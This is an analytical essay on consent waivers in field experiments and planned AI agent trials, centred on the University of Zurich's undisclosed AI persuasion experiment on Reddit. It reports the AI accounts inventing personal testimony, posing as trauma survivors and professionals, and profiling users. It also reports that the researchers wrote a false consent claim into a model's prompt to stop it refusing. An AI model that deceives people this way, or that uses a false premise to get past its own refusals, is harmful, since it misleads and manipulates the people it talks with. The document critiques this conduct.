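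Patient death rates under the flexible rules later proved no worse, by the margin the researchers had set in advance. This answers only part of the complaint, because the first-year doctors could not easily refuse a schedule their employer had set, and the committee had judged the risk minimal before anyone had the data. An agent that a company puts to work alongside its own staff would raise the same problem, because employees can't ignore a colleague the way they can delete a stranger's email.

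### Telling people without asking them

Researchers with a waiver often tell participants nothing. In *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should notify participants by default and need a specific justification for not doing so, because informing people has uses besides obtaining consent. People may want to know that they are in a study even if nobody needs their permission. Telling them can also show respect, help them understand the research and their own contribution, let them raise concerns, secure their cooperation, and give them reason to trust the researchers.

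Their best argument is that a committee can't foresee one person's particular objection, because it decides before the study starts and on behalf of the participants in general. For instance, a hall manager might be in a legal dispute with the company that built the agent. She can raise that objection herself if she knows about the trial.

The paper describes five trials that had waivers and informed people anyway. Each gave a telephone number for questions or for opting out.

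| Trial | What it tested | How people learned of it | How much they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiME | Longer dialysis sessions | A document for each eligible patient, and posters | Purpose, procedures and privacy protections |
| ICD-Pieces | Support for doctors treating patients with kidney disease, diabetes and high blood pressure | Posters, flyers and handouts | Sponsor, study details and privacy protections |
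| Nudge | Text messages to help patients keep taking heart medicines | A letter to every participant | Sponsor, purpose, study details and privacy protections |
| EMBED | Software to help emergency doctors treat opioid addiction | Posters for doctors and patients, plus emails and staff meetings for doctors | Study details, for the doctors |
| ACP-PEACE | Training and videos to help older patients plan their care | Posters in clinics | Only that researchers were using anonymous health records |

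O'Rourke and colleagues describe what these trials did but not what effects the notices had, and they call for research on those effects. They concede that notices can change behaviour, that enough people may opt out to bias the results, and that few people may read a poster. They leave committees to decide whether to offer an opt-out, but think researchers need a compelling reason to deny one.

An agent trial could use a notice like the poster in ACP-PEACE. For example, a booking website could tell every venue that researchers will be testing AI agents on the site between March and June, and include a link for opting out. Managers would not know which enquiries were tests. Some would become suspicious of genuine customers, as members of a panel might, and this could make the figures for a single agent less accurate. But every manager would get the notice before hearing from an agent, and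 those who object could easily opt out.

### Invented students and real professors

The hiring experiments with invented candidates are correspondence studies. Researchers also send requests from invented people to landlords, officials and professors. The requests match except for one trait, such as a name that suggests the sender's race. Because the researchers assign the names at random, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the names.

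Katherine Milkman, Modupe Akinola and Dolly Chugh published one of the largest such studies of universities in 2012. They sent 6,548 American professors one email each from an invented student who was interested in a doctorate and wanted a ten-minute meeting. Half the students asked to meet that day and half in a week. When the meeting was a week away, professors agreed to see white men 26 per cent more often than women and members of ethnic minorities. The gap almost disappeared for same-day meetings. The researchers cancelled the meetings and later explained the study to the professors by email.

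If each professor spent five minutes on the request, the study took up about 546 hours of their time, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. No individual lost much, but some had rearranged a day for a fictional student. Real students may also be harmed if professors become slower to answer strangers.

The main defence of such studies is still that other ways of measuring discrimination are weak. People who discriminate may not admit it in a survey, or even know it, and records of past decisions rarely include two applicants who differ only in race.

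This defence is strong, but whether it applies depends on what the study measures. Professors and employers have a duty to treat applicants fairly, and those who treat them unfairly have a motive to hide it. A hall manager who haggles with a booking agent breaches no duty and has nothing to hide. A team could therefore use the defence for a study in which an agent checks whether landlords turn away tenants on benefits, but not for one that measures whether the agent gets good prices.

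### Humphreys on responsibility

The political scientist Macartan Humphreys thinks that rules written for medicine fit such research badly. In *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation* (2015), he gives the example of community groups that want to know whether street lights reduce violent crime in slums. The subjects are the criminals, who would not consent and will not benefit. The groups themselves may be most at risk, since the criminals could retaliate, but ethics review concentrates on the subjects.

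Humphreys also asks who is responsible when a partner carries out the intervention and researchers only study it. Under what he calls the "spheres of ethics" argument, the partner is responsible for the intervention, by the standards of its own field, and the researchers are responsible for the research. A university could argue, for example, that a company was going to release its booking agent anyway and that the university only measured the results.

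He sets two conditions on the argument. The partner has to be independent, since otherwise researchers could advise on a trial as consultants and then analyze the results as if they had played no part in it. A company that chose which managers to contact because the university wanted a balanced sample would not meet this condition. The researchers also need reason to think the partner's own standards are acceptable, and a hobbyist who leaves an agent to run unattended would probably fail on that count.

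Humphreys distinguishes three things a person can lose when nobody asks for consent: the choice of whether to take part, control over her own behaviour (because she acts on incomplete information), and a say in how researchers use what she did. A hall manager regains only the last of these if the team explains its trial afterwards and offers to delete her data.

He lists eight approaches to consent, several of which could replace a waiver in an agent trial. With proxy consent, a manager names someone she trusts, who hears the full plan and decides for her while she doesn't know the details. With "superset consent", she reads descriptions of several experiments and marks each one she would accept, without learning which will happen. With "package consent", she agrees to take part in whichever one she is assigned. Package consent is weaker, because she might agree because one experiment appeals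 to her and then get one she would have refused.

With inferred consent, researchers describe the study to a sample of people similar to the participants and ask whether they would take part. This is cheap and far better than guessing. But if 190 of 200 managers in the sample say yes, a trial that contacts 10,000 managers would still include about 500 who would have said no. A committee can use the survey to estimate how many people it is overruling, but not to identify them. The FDA declined to require evidence that most people would agree, saying this would delay low-risk research, but it lets committees consider whether participants would be likely to object.

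The American Political Science Association went further in 2020, when it adopted principles telling researchers not to leave ethical judgement to review boards. Under the principles, researchers should generally seek consent from the people they deal with directly, especially if the risk is more than minimal or those people might plausibly refuse. They should think carefully before deceiving anyone, consider the effect on people outside the study, and avoid compromising political processes without consent. Researchers who depart from the principles should say so and explain why in their published work.

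Under the refusal clause of the 2020 principles, expecting people to refuse is a reason to ask for their consent. Researchers often request a waiver in this situation because many refusals would bias the sample. The word "generally" leaves room for waivers in studies of discrimination, whose subjects have a motive to refuse, but it is weak support for a waiver when a team merely expects people to find its agent annoying.

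### Whether a harmless study can wrong someone

Some critics object to waivers even when nobody suffers. Several people who wrote to the FDA argued that a waiver itself damages participants' rights, because participants lose the chance to object, withdraw or seek a remedy. O'Rourke and colleagues note that a strict libertarian would never allow a waiver, however valuable the study.

The fourth condition must refer to rights other than the right to consent, such as privacy or the constitutional rights that the FDA mentions. If going without consent always damaged a person's rights, no study could meet the condition, and the waiver provision would have no use. But the critics can accept this reading and reply that the regulations permit something wrong.

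Humphreys gives the counterexample of a surprise birthday party. The organisers deliberately deny their friend a choice, yet few people would say they had wronged her. The comparison is limited because the party is for her benefit, while a correspondence study takes a professor's time for someone else's benefit. A better comparison is a stranger who asks for directions he doesn't need, to see how helpful people are. Most of us would forgive him for taking a minute of our time but would resent losing an hour. If that is right, the wrong is real but can be small, and a sufficiently important result can outweigh it. A committee then has to judge how much time and deception the result justifies, even if the study does no harm.

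### Awards from bots on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit is close to an agent trial, although its messages came from a fixed script. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people react differently to praise from a human and from a bot. Between April 2025 and January 2026, their software searched 12 general-interest forums for recent contributions by fairly inexperienced users. Filters, including one that used the language model GPT-4, removed contributions on sensitive topics such as mental illness.

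The researchers then randomly assigned each contribution to one of nine conditions. In eight, the user received a public award worth $1 and a short private message. The sender looked like either an ordinary user or a bot that introduced itself with "beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the contribution had won a lottery. Users in the ninth condition received nothing. The final data covered 2,442 contributions, about 270 per condition.

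People were more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot, but the awards did not make anyone more active. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer and shorter contributions over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing.

That last result may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to correct for making many comparisons, but reported uncorrected figures. The probability of so large a difference in the length of contributions arising by chance alone was 0.009. Multiplying that by eight, the number of comparisons with the group that received no award, gives 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also tested several other outcomes, which this correction does not account for.

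Oda and colleagues did not ask for consent because the experiment depended on realism, and the London School of Economics approved the design. They acknowledge mild deception, since software also ran the "human" accounts and the reason given for an award had nothing to do with what the user had written. Reddit had stopped letting outside programs give awards automatically, so the team had its software operate a web browser as a person would. After six months, Reddit hid two of the "human" accounts from other users.

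The team planned to explain the study in a single public Reddit post after publication, listing the accounts they had used. They considered private messages unworkable because users would be unlikely to remember the award. That is debatable, since a message could have named the award and the date. A public post may be proportionate for a $1 award and a sentence of praise, but most recipients will probably never see it. The team also downloaded the discussions that followed, including the usernames of people who had only replied to a recipient. These bystanders have even less reason to look for an explanation.

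The risk was at least easy to judge, because the researchers had written every message and none was longer than 100 characters. They also considered having GPT-4 add public comments, but dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive and might have annoyed people. But in the University of Zurich's experiment, the AI accounts wrote their own arguments.

### Certifying an agent's risk in advance

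An agent writes its messages during the trial, so a committee can't read them beforehand. Rehearsals give some evidence of what the agent will do, but less than a team might hope.

Let q be the chance that a single conversation goes seriously wrong, for example because the agent threatens legal action. If the team rehearses n conversations, the chance that none goes wrong is (1 − q)ⁿ. If none does, the highest value of q still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/n, the value at which this chance is 5 per cent.

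After 300 clean rehearsals, the true rate of serious incidents could still be 1 in 100, which would mean 50 in a trial with 5,000 hall managers. To be fairly confident of no more than one serious incident on average, the team would need 15,000 clean rehearsals, three times as many conversations as the trial itself. Even then, simulated managers or willing volunteers may not provoke the agent in the ways strangers do.

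The committee would do better to approve firm limits on the agent, such as a cap on its messages, than to try to predict its behaviour. The Common Rule also lets a committee appoint an observer, who could read a sample of transcripts each day. The committee should ask for regular reviews, because many minimal-risk studies no longer require them by default. Under the FDA's rule, a waiver lapses if a change to the study raises the risk above minimal. A team testing an agent should treat a new version of the underlying model as a change that the committee has to review.

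The condition on identifiable data favours deleting names and addresses as soon as possible, but the team needs them to meet the condition on later information, which involves explaining the study afterwards. It can meet both by storing the addresses apart from the transcripts, sending the explanation within days, and then deleting the addresses. The condition on rights and welfare should rule out projects such as Matplotlib, which had already refused unattended agents. A waiver does not remove other legal duties, such as the American requirement of prior consent for many calls with an AI voice.

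None of the five conditions deals with burdens that accumulate across studies. Suppose that 60 teams each send a hall manager one test enquiry in a year, and each enquiry takes her ten minutes. She loses ten hours, but each committee considers only its own study's ten minutes and approves it. Correspondence studies rarely imposed this much combined burden because researchers had to design each one by hand, whereas agents make it easy to contact the same people repeatedly.

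Two commenters on the FDA's draft suggested using a central register of participants to track the combined effects of minimal-risk studies. The FDA refused, partly because such a register could leak health information or link records that had been separate. Those risks are a good reason not to list patients by name, but a weaker objection to a register of business addresses, held by an independent body, that records only when a research agent last wrote to each one. Teams could check it before a trial and leave out anyone contacted in the past six months, and a manager could add her own address to refuse all such tests.

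## The Zurich experiment on Reddit and permission from communities

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million subscribers. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that convince them, which leaves a public record of successful persuasion. The researchers did not ask anyone for consent. They also broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and the volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended.

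### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their procedure in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 contributions to Reddit and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

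The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. The team posted the winning reply from one of its accounts after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent", and added that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions. The researchers presumably included these statements so that the model would not refuse the task.

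Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent, and human comments 3 per cent. The gap between personalised and generic replies could easily be chance, so the experiment offers no good evidence that profiling people helped.

These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the agents had answered by then, because the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or 7.7 per cent. That is more than twice the human rate, compared with six times in the draft. The human rate might also fall if it included deleted posts, so the true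 ratio is uncertain.

The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions but not between AI and human authors. People choose which posts to answer, and their 3 per cent success rate includes careless replies, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the agents with individual members who commented regularly, and the personalised replies did better than about 99 per cent of those members. A delta shows only that someone publicly conceded a point, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a week later.

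### Why the counts differ

The researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running, and its figure of 1,061 counts posts. The later figure of 1,783 counts comments. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, gave the number of comments as 1,700 in an interview with the podcast Community Signal. The archive the moderators later released holds 1,532 comments, so about 250 are missing.

Sources also differ on the number of accounts. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives the research group's figure of 13. MacGregor explained that the team had deployed about 31, but that Reddit's filters had blocked many of them before their comments appeared. The archive covers 33 accounts, probably including blocked ones, so readers may never have seen some of its comments.

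### What the agents wrote

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in each archived comment and checked samples of the labels by hand. They found that 93 per cent of the comments disagreed with the poster or corrected them, although 73 per cent conceded or acknowledged something. Three-quarters cited outside authorities such as research or laws. The agent referred to an identity such as age, nationality or politics in 46 per cent of the comments, and claimed an identity of its own in 43 per cent.

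According to The Decoder, agents posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans. One account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers still said, in a comment quoted in a press report on the AI Incident Database, that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions".

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 65 per cent of the comments appealed to first-person experience. A language model has never taught a class or fought in a war, so if the labels are right, about 990 comments contained invented testimony, which goes well beyond failing to mention that the author was an AI. A member of the team had read each of these comments.

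The agents also often encouraged weak reasoning. In 44 per cent of comments, the agent used a vivid example in place of evidence that something was common, and in 24 per cent it dismissed evidence against its position. Human commenters do this too, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the agents with people in the same discussions. They relied instead on earlier research, in which most human counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority. Their analysis also does not show which tactics earned deltas.

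### The committee's advice and the aftermath

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a researcher then employed by the University of Zurich submitted the plan for the experiment to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. Of the four studies proposed, it was the only one with AI accounts. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

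None of this advice was binding. The draft cites the committee's approval, but the researchers did not follow the committee's second and third recommendations. The university later said that it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. MacGregor thinks the system was mainly at fault, because somebody should have had the power to stop the study. A committee that can only advise does not give participants enough protection to justify a waiver of consent, because the case for deciding on their behalf depends on the committee being able to reject the study.

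On 17 March 2025 the researchers emailed the moderators about the experiment. MacGregor says the researchers answered questions readily and handed over the list of accounts and the ethics documents. He believes they meant well, which he says is a minority view among the moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule, but argued that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it.

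The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. If the principal investigator was the lead researcher who had already left, the warning could probably achieve little.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish and apologised more fully. The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before such experiments. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit refined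 its automated detection.

The university also began an internal investigation. Zurich's data-protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo in 2025 that the profiling concerned her but she had not opened a formal inquiry. She first had to find out whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers. The claim that the lead researcher had left therefore made it harder both to investigate from outside and to establish the university's own responsibility.

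### The experiment against the conditions for a waiver

The American conditions for waiving consent are a reasonable standard for this study, even though they did not apply to it, because they test the researchers' defence. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gives a similar checklist in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She would ask whether the risk is low, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge is worth having. Participants must then get an explanation and a chance to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission.

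The university's view of the risk has some merit. People on the forum argue with strangers every day, and at least one of the archived AI comments is a harmless defence of Costco's roast chicken. But Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. Someone who writes about an assault may trust a reply from an apparent counsellor and act on it. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen this from the plan. The team had less excuse, because it was reading the comments during the experiment and could have stopped when the AI first posed as a survivor.

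The researchers had a stronger case that they could not practicably ask first than their remark about disclosure suggests. Labelling an argument as AI-written seems to make little difference to its effect, so a label alone might not have ruined the study. In the draft, they argue more convincingly that earlier experiments used paid volunteers who knew researchers were watching, so the results may not show how people change their minds in ordinary conversation. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. This involved no unsuspecting members but could not show whether a live poster would be persuaded.

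Later experiments have come closer to ordinary conditions without using somebody else's forum. Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI against trained human persuaders and measured real donations. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without announcing it. After eight weeks their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift produced by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

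These results, which the Zurich team could not have known in 2024, suggest that the forum was a less realistic setting than it looked. Its members had asked for arguments against their views, which few people do when they read the news or chat with an assistant. The experiment measured how well AI persuades people who make that request, and its findings may not apply well to other people.

The profiling is hard to defend under the condition on identifiable information. Many researchers study public Reddit posts without asking, and Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a finding that only 13.9 per cent of such studies mention an ethics board or anything similar. Guessing someone's ethnicity and politics to change their mind goes much further than analysing what they wrote. A test of personalised arguments needs personal facts, but volunteers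 could have supplied them. The moderators also accused the team of adding the personalisation without a new ethics review.

The study also fails the condition on rights and welfare, because members were relying on a rule that the researchers knowingly broke. The researchers did better than most operators of unannounced agent trials at informing people afterwards, because they had always planned to disclose the experiment. But the posters learned of it from the moderators' announcement. After the apology, MacGregor still did not know whether the team would delete all the data or whether anyone could notify everyone who had talked to an agent.

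The researchers could have avoided several of these failures with little loss to the science. A private message to each poster after the period for measuring deltas could not have affected the result. Dropping the profiling would have lost one comparison and left the generic condition intact. Banning invented identities might well have lowered the agents' success rate, but it would have made that rate more informative. Nobody can now tell how much of their success came from better arguments and how much from false biographies.

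Asking the moderators for permission might have ended the experiment. They say they would have objected, and the researchers seem to have expected this. That risk to the study was not a reason to avoid asking.

### Harm to the forum as a whole

The researchers considered whether each comment might upset the person who read it. MacGregor argues that they missed the main harm, which was to the community. If members suspect that the veteran or nurse replying to them is software, they have less reason to take testimony seriously, and a forum for changing minds depends on people doing so. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the community could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to humans.

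A committee that assesses participants one at a time will miss a harm of this kind, which also affects people who never interacted with an agent. Someone who joins the forum a year later may get a cooler reception because members have become warier of new accounts, and moderators may be less willing to help honest researchers.

The moderators were trying to keep bots out, and the team made that harder by adding more. A sceptic could reply that other people's bots were already posting on Reddit, so the experiment only exposed misplaced trust. There is some truth in this, as MacGregor had noticed one of the team's accounts before he became a moderator and took it for part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign. But the point also counts against the study, because if bots were common, some of the posters who awarded deltas may have been bots too.

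The moderators cared so much about publication because of the harm to the community. They feared that a paper in a prominent journal would turn the forum into a "sandbox for researchers". The university thought the findings too valuable to suppress. The draft was already circulating, so keeping the findings out of a journal did not keep them secret. It also meant that no peer reviewer examined the discarded posts. But it denied the team, which had ignored the forum's rules, the usual reward of publication. If journals publish such work anyway, a community's refusal has no effect on researchers who decide not to ask permission.

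### What a gatekeeper can permit

Researchers who randomise whole groups have faced this problem for longer. Testing a new teaching method on entire schools affects each school as an institution as well as its pupils. The Ottawa Statement says researchers should get a gatekeeper's permission if the study may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide for the group. Researchers should also consult the group if the intervention affects those interests. The gatekeeper may not consent on behalf of individual members, and the gatekeeper's permission does not remove the need for members' consent where research ethics requires it.

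Hurst applies the same reasoning to Reddit. Researchers ask a school's administration before running a study there, and she thinks moderators protect their forum in a similar way. Members accept moderators' decisions about what may appear on the forum, which gives moderators the authority an experimenter needs, even though they are not elected and most of the almost four million subscribers have probably never dealt with one.

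Permission also has to come from everyone whose rules the experiment would break. The Zurich experiment broke both the forum's rules and Reddit's user agreement, which the moderators had no power to waive. Permission from Reddit alone would not have been enough either, because a company that owns a platform may profit from selling data or testing AI, which makes it a poor judge of what a community there can tolerate. A booking website that planned to sell its own AI agent would have the same conflict of interest if it gave permission on behalf of hall managers.

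Gatekeepers can reasonably authorise whatever is within their own powers. Moderators can let an AI account post despite a rule against it, limit it to certain topics, require a person to read its comments, and shut it down. They can't decide that a particular member is willing to be deceived or profiled, because they don't know what that member would object to and the member never gave them that power. Similarly, a head teacher can let researchers into a classroom, but this doesn't commit any child to answering questions about home.

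Some online experiments fit easily within these limits. In 2016 the researcher J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a forum that then had 13 million subscribers, to test whether displaying the rules changes how people behave. Software put a notice of the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers' compliance with the rules rose there by more than 8 percentage points, and their participation rose by 70 per cent on average. The notice deceived nobody, and the moderators could have posted it at any time without asking permission.

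The ChangeMyView moderators are also open to research. One told Retraction Watch that they are happy to provide data and help, especially to people who approach them beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. They objected to the Zurich team because it had not asked and because it was manipulating members. An agent trial is likely to raise the objection about manipulation even when the researchers have asked, so a team can't assume that a forum that welcomes data analysis will welcome an agent.

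### Consultation without a veto

Researchers can also ask members of a group for their views without asking them to decide. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* that this should be the normal practice when medical researchers plan to waive consent, because a committee may overlook burdens that patients would notice at once. They add that consultation forces researchers to justify the study to people like those they will enrol, and gives the eventual participants some assurance that their interests were considered.

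Consultation can reveal problems with a trial. One dialysis trial failed to lengthen patients' sessions by much. Its researchers thought the main obstacle was that patients did not want to stay longer than others at the same centre, and said afterwards that more consultation might have led to a better design. In another trial, on care after a stroke, former patients revised the notice for participants because they worried that describing ordinary care as inferior might interfere with people's recovery.

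Largent and colleagues stress that the people consulted neither consent for others nor have a veto. That is sensible for a panel of patients, who have no authority over anyone else's treatment, but it does not apply to moderators, who decide whether an agent may post. If ten members of a forum dislike a proposed trial, the team should weigh their reasons, but if the moderators refuse, the team has no permission to be there. A team should therefore keep consulting members separate from asking moderators for permission, and should not call a conversation with moderators "consultation" when it intends to go ahead whatever they say.

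Largent and colleagues accept that some researchers will treat consultation as a formality to make a waiver look acceptable, and advise seeking out people who disagree. They want consultation to happen early, while the researchers can still change the design or give up the waiver. The Zurich team talked with the moderators after the last comment had been posted, when little remained to discuss except the apology, the data and the paper.

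### What a community's answer can show

American emergency research has the most formal version of this procedure. Researchers may enrol some patients who cannot consent, but they must first consult the communities those patients will come from and publicly disclose the plan. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for a trial of a blood-clotting treatment for people with severe injuries. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram reached 11.8 million people around 52 hospitals and linked to web pages with information about the trial, a survey and instructions for opting out.

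The researchers received 17,206 survey replies. Of the respondents, 60.6 per cent said they would want to be in the study if they were badly injured and could not consent, 15.2 per cent said they would not, and 21.1 per cent did not know. Yet 88.0 per cent thought the study should take place in their community. The researchers note that the order of the questions may explain part of the gap, since people may have grown more comfortable with the trial as they went along. But a person can consistently think that a study should take place in their community and not want to be in it, so a community's approval cannot stand in for a member's consent.

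Only four people asked to opt out, although the survey figures imply that about 2,600 respondents would not want to take part. The number of requests is a poor measure of how many people objected, since at the typical hospital the main page received about 2,900 views and the page on opting out received 12. A team that posts a notice of its agent trial should check how many people saw the opt-out instructions before it treats silence as agreement.

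When the survey asked people why they were concerned, 38.2 per cent said that patients should not lose the right to consent for themselves, while about a quarter did not know or preferred not to answer. Stephens and colleagues suggest that those who cited the right to consent had misunderstood, or that the question was badly worded, because the survey had already said that patients would be unable to consent. Some may have misunderstood, but others may have been rejecting the procedure, and researchers who consult the public should be slow to treat that as confusion.

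The survey's sample was also small and self-selected, with about one reply for every 700 people the advertisements reached. American rules don't set a minimum number of replies or level of support for a trial, and all 52 hospitals got approval. A committee can learn from this kind of consultation what the objections are and roughly how common they might be. For a forum, researchers would still need a decision from the moderators.

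### Whether an announcement ends the realism

The concern that people will behave differently if they know about an experiment is no reason to hide it from a forum's moderators. If the research team tells only the moderators, posters behave as they would have done anyway, and the main change is that moderators leave up comments they might otherwise remove. The study would still need a waiver of consent from an ethics committee, because the members would not have agreed to take part.

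Telling every member is harder. Suppose the moderators had pinned a notice to the top of the forum saying that some replies over the next four months would come from AI accounts run by researchers. The agents would probably have earned fewer deltas because members would have been suspicious. In the draft, the delta rate is 16.8 per cent for generic AI replies and 2.7 per cent for human comments. If the notice had halved the agents' rate and left the human rate alone, the agents would still have earned deltas about three times as often as people. The notice would have had to cut the agents' rate by 84 per cent to remove their lead.

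The margin is smaller on the totals for the whole experiment. Halving the agents' rate of 7.7 per cent would leave it just under 4 per cent, and a cut of 65 per cent would bring it down to the human level. So a notice would have made the size of the agents' advantage uncertain, but probably would not have hidden a large one. Comparisons among the three AI conditions would have been more reliable, because every poster would have read the same notice.

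The team could also have estimated how much the notice changed people's behaviour. Deltas are public, so it could have compared how often posters awarded them to human commenters before and after the announcement. A fall would suggest that members had become harder to persuade in general, though it would not measure any extra suspicion of the agents.

People could also mark a post as open to research when they submit it. Only those posts would receive AI replies, and the posters wouldn't know which replies came from an AI. If one poster in five had agreed, the experiment would have needed about 20 months instead of four to reach the same number of posts, and the volunteers might have been easier to persuade than other posters. To inform people who only read the discussion, the researchers could edit each AI comment after a few days to say that an AI wrote it.

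The moderators could still have refused any of these arrangements. Months of suspicion could damage the forum even if the researchers were completely open, and the moderators might reasonably have decided that the findings were not worth that risk. The researchers could then have recruited people elsewhere or set up their own forum, though the conversations would have been less natural.

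## Which design fits which kind of agent trial

The Zurich team could have tested AI persuasion with a pinned notice, with volunteers or on its own forum, and would have answered a slightly different question with each. Two guides help researchers choose among such designs, though neither fits AI agents very well.

### Two existing guides

Under the consent flowchart that Sen and colleagues drew up for social challenge studies, researchers should first try to get informed consent from each individual. If the scale of the study, the participants' anonymity or the public setting makes this impossible, they can seek a community's agreement, post public notices or ask an ethics committee for a waiver. Researchers who use deception or delay their explanation must also consider whether anyone could identify or harm the participants, and whether to inform them later or let them opt out.

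Sen and colleagues also want researchers to show that no alternative method would do. They admit that social researchers nearly always have some alternative, so they ask whether the alternative would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. That test is too easy to pass, because a live trial is almost always more realistic than the alternatives. A better test would be whether the extra realism could change the answer.

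The flowchart works when researchers know whom they will expose and to what. If an agent picks a hall manager halfway through a trial, the team couldn't have considered her when it answered the flowchart's first question. Sen and colleagues leave open whether the researchers, the platform or both are responsible when a bot makes its own decisions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a sensible answer in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He says people create agents and give them tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that".

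Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, discuss bots that replace confederates, the people who play a part in an experiment on the researchers' instructions. Stanley Milgram's confederates, for example, stood on a pavement looking up at a building, and passers-by looked up too. Krafft and colleagues propose three guidelines for bots:

- A bot should expose people only to what they would meet anyway. Researchers should therefore use bots only on sites that already have them, and should avoid unusual behaviour such as messaging random strangers.
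- Researchers should reduce harm with keyword filters, prepared content and, for sensitive subjects, partial human supervision.
- They should assess each site separately, and look for a way to let people opt in.

These guidelines assume that researchers can check a bot's behaviour before they release it. In the experiments Krafft and colleagues describe, researchers choose what to vary, such as the bot's apparent gender or how often it posts. An agent trial, by contrast, is partly meant to discover how the agent behaves. Krafft and colleagues think keyword filters could have prevented much of the offensive material posted by Tay, a Microsoft bot that learned from Twitter users. But a keyword filter would not have caught the AI Village agents' claim that Heifer had validated their tool, because the claim was false but its wording was harmless.

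### Five questions, in order

A team planning an agent trial can ask these questions in order, since an early answer may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Can simulated users or paid participants answer the research question? If so, the team has no need to involve strangers.
2. Which fact must stay hidden? If none, ordinary consent is enough. Broad consent can hide the date of a test, and agreed deception can hide its purpose. Deferred or waived consent is only for trials in which people can't know beforehand that research is under way.
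3. Can the team trace the targets afterwards? If not, it can't debrief them individually or ask for deferred consent, so it needs a gatekeeper's permission and a public notice, and the trial must be harmless enough for those to suffice.
4. Can software or a person keep the agent within fixed limits? If not, it should not deal with strangers.
5. Who bears the burden? If it falls on people who gain nothing from the trial, the team should pay them, contact fewer of them or give up the trial.

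Simulated users are cheap but too easy for an agent to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 paid people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their details at once and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, which inflated its success rate. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that averages six kinds of resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. That simulator reacted to errors much as people did (87.6, against 93.5 between groups of people) but communicated in a very different style (45.1, against 87.4).

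An agent's success rate in simulation also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to 9 percentage points, and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A team can use simulation to find an agent's obvious faults before testing it on people, but should not trust the simulated success rate.

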